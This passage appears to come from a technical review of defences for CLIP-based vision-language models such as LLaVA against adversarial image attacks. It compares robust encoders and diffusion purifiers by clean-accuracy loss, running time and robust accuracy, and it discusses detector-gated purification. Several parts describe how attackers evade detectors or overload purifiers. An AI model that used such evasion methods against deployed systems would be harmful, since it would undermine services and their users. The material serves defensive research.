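| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the first row and scores one point lower on captioning and four points lower on TextVQA. These drops are much smaller than FARE's, so robustness doesn't require a large loss of clean accuracy. AdvXLCLIP-L also beats the larger AdvXL-G on every measure in the table, which suggests that the extra ImageNet stage hurts performance by narrowing what the encoder can recognise.

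However, training these encoders on attacked images at web scale takes far more computing than FARE's 0.2%, and the researchers also retrained LLaVA to work with them. They describe FARE as a plug-and-play method, so part of its disadvantage may come from not retraining LLaVA. A score of 53 caption points out of 120 also means that the attack still ruins many captions.

The researchers also trained LLaVA's language part on attacked images. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised the average caption score over two sets of photographs from 41.6 to 43.5 under the strongest attack, but lowered it from 96.1 to 92.1 on unaltered images. With plain CLIP, the score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under attack was zero. A language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder that gives it the wrong embedding.

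### Seconds per image

Zhang, Bi and colleagues timed CLIP and several defences on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using one Nvidia 4090 graphics card. CLIP took 0.00036 seconds per image and CLIPure-Diff took 0.01. LM-EDM, which changes the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model, took 0.25. DiffPure took 2.22 seconds, about 6,000 times as long as CLIP. At those speeds, CLIP would process a million images in six minutes, and DiffPure would take nearly 26 days.

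Newer purifiers need several denoiser passes per step. Wesego and Rooshenas timed TARO in runs of five steps, in which TARO-2 uses the denoiser ten times. Most of their tests used 20 random runs per image. If those runs also had five steps, TARO-2 needed 200 denoiser passes per image, and a user would need as many to get the published accuracy.

A fine-tuned encoder is as fast as the original, so a busy service would soon spend more time on purification than on fine-tuning. Suppose a training pass takes three times as long as encoding an image. At the speed measured for CLIP, FARE's 28 million passes would then take about eight hours, in which DiffPure could process fewer than 14,000 images. This estimate leaves out data loading and assumes that the 4090 could run the training at full speed. Even if FARE's training took a hundred times longer, it would take less time than DiffPure after 1.4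 million images.

The purifier that needs the least computing time is random noise without a denoiser. In the June 2026 study, adding noise to attacked images raised plain LLaVA's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered images. The gain held even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. The researchers caution that it doesn't hold against fully adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the image is processed.

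### Does the 2% overhead include the vote?

Akbarian and colleagues report that purification takes 0.3 seconds with their VAE and 0.11 seconds with their diffusion model, while the rest of the pipeline (ImageBind, the image generator and the classifier) takes 18.28 seconds. They conclude that purification adds less than 2% to the computing time.

They don't say whether the 0.3 seconds covers one purified copy or all ten. If it covers one, ten copies take 3 seconds, or 16% of the pipeline's time. The generator takes more time. It has to run ten times, because the vote needs ten labels and each label in their main experiment requires its own regenerated image.

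The defence that scored 43% takes roughly ten times as long as no defence, unless the hardware can process several copies at once. This is true whether 18.28 seconds is the time for one run or for all ten. In the first case, ten runs take about three minutes; in the second, an undefended system would need only 1.8 seconds. The 2% figure applies to a single purified image, which got the right label only 22% of the time with the VAE.

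The diffusion model's time also looks odd because its standard deviation, 0.18 seconds, is larger than its average, although no run can take less than zero seconds. One slow first run of 1.9 seconds followed by 99 runs of 0.09 seconds would produce this average and standard deviation.

The overhead also depends on the task. In zero-shot classification, the downstream step only computes a few cosine similarities, so producing ten answers takes little longer than producing ten encodings. The VAE would take most of the time there, since its 0.3 seconds is about 800 times what CLIP took in the other test (on different hardware). For tasks that use a generator, averaging the ten embeddings and running the generator once would avoid most of the overhead, but Akbarian and colleagues didn't test whether this preserves the accuracy.

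### Purifying only suspicious images

A cheap detector could send only suspicious images to the purifier. Suppose it raises a false alarm on a share $a$ of unaltered images and catches a share $d$ of attacked ones. With $C_0$ and $C_P$ for clean accuracy without and with the purifier, and $R_P$ for robust accuracy when every image goes through it, the system would get roughly

$$\text{clean}=(1-a)\,C_0+a\,C_P,\qquad \text{robust}=d\,R_P.$$

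DiffPure lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.5% to 71.2%, a fall of 5.3 points. With a detector that triggers purification and has a false alarm rate of 5%, clean accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points, and the average purification time per clean image would drop from 2.22 seconds to 0.11. If the detector missed a tenth of the attacks, robust accuracy would fall by a tenth of its value, because the second formula assumes that every missed attack succeeds.

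The formulas underestimate the harm from false alarms, which may fall mostly on unusual images, such as satellite pictures or pages of text, that purifiers damage most. An attacker could also send many images that trigger the alarm to keep the slow purifier busy.

Detectors need a signal that separates attacked images from unaltered ones. In the June 2026 study, when LLaVA used plain CLIP, noise moved the features of attacked images much further than those of unaltered images. With the most robust encoder, noise moved both about equally, so this signal wouldn't work there.

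Attackers can also evade a detector. JPEG-resistant illusions are nearly as stable under small changes as ordinary photographs, and the "avoid" attack on ATAC worked without triggering its alarm. A test of selective purification therefore has to attack the encoder, detector and purifier together, which is harder than attacking a purifier that is always on.

### The costs side by side

The rows below cover different images and attacks, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. The last column gives selected results, which don't always come from the hardest test of each defence.

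| Defence | Loss on unaltered images | Extra running time | Training | Selected tests, and what remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with vote | none measured | 0.3 s or more, plus nine more downstream runs | none | fixed attack, probably 16/255: 43% |
| DiffCAP | 0.7 points on Caltech101, 8.8 on TextVQA | several encodings and a diffusion run | none | fixed attack, 4/255: 80.9% on Caltech101 |
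| DiffPure | 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-10, about 5 on ImageNet | 2.2 s | none | adaptive PGD, 8/255: 46.8% on CIFAR-10; DiffBreak's low-frequency attack on a version of DiffPure: 0% |
| TARO-2-AA | 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 | several denoiser passes per step, often 20 runs | a model of perturbations | adaptive AutoAttack, 8/255: 87.5% of 128 CIFAR-10 images |
| CLIPure-Diff | 2.4 points over 13 sets | 0.01 s | none | adaptive gradient attack, 8/255: 0% on CIFAR-10 |
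| ATAC | 2.4 points over 13 sets | five more encodings | none | adaptive attack, 4/255: 7.7% over six sets |
| TeCoA-4 | 18.9 points over 13 sets | none | about 0.2% of CLIP's | gradient attack on the encoder, 4/255: 31.9% over 13 sets |
| FARE-4 | 12.0 points over 13 sets | none | about 0.2% of CLIP's | gradient attack on the encoder, 4/255: 32.4% over 13 sets; gradient attack on all of LLaVA, 8/255: 17.9 of 108.7 caption points |
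| AdvXLCLIP-L in LLaVA | 1 caption point, 4 points on TextVQA | none | web-scale training, then LLaVA's | gradient attack on all of LLaVA, 8/255: 53.1 of 120.3 caption points |
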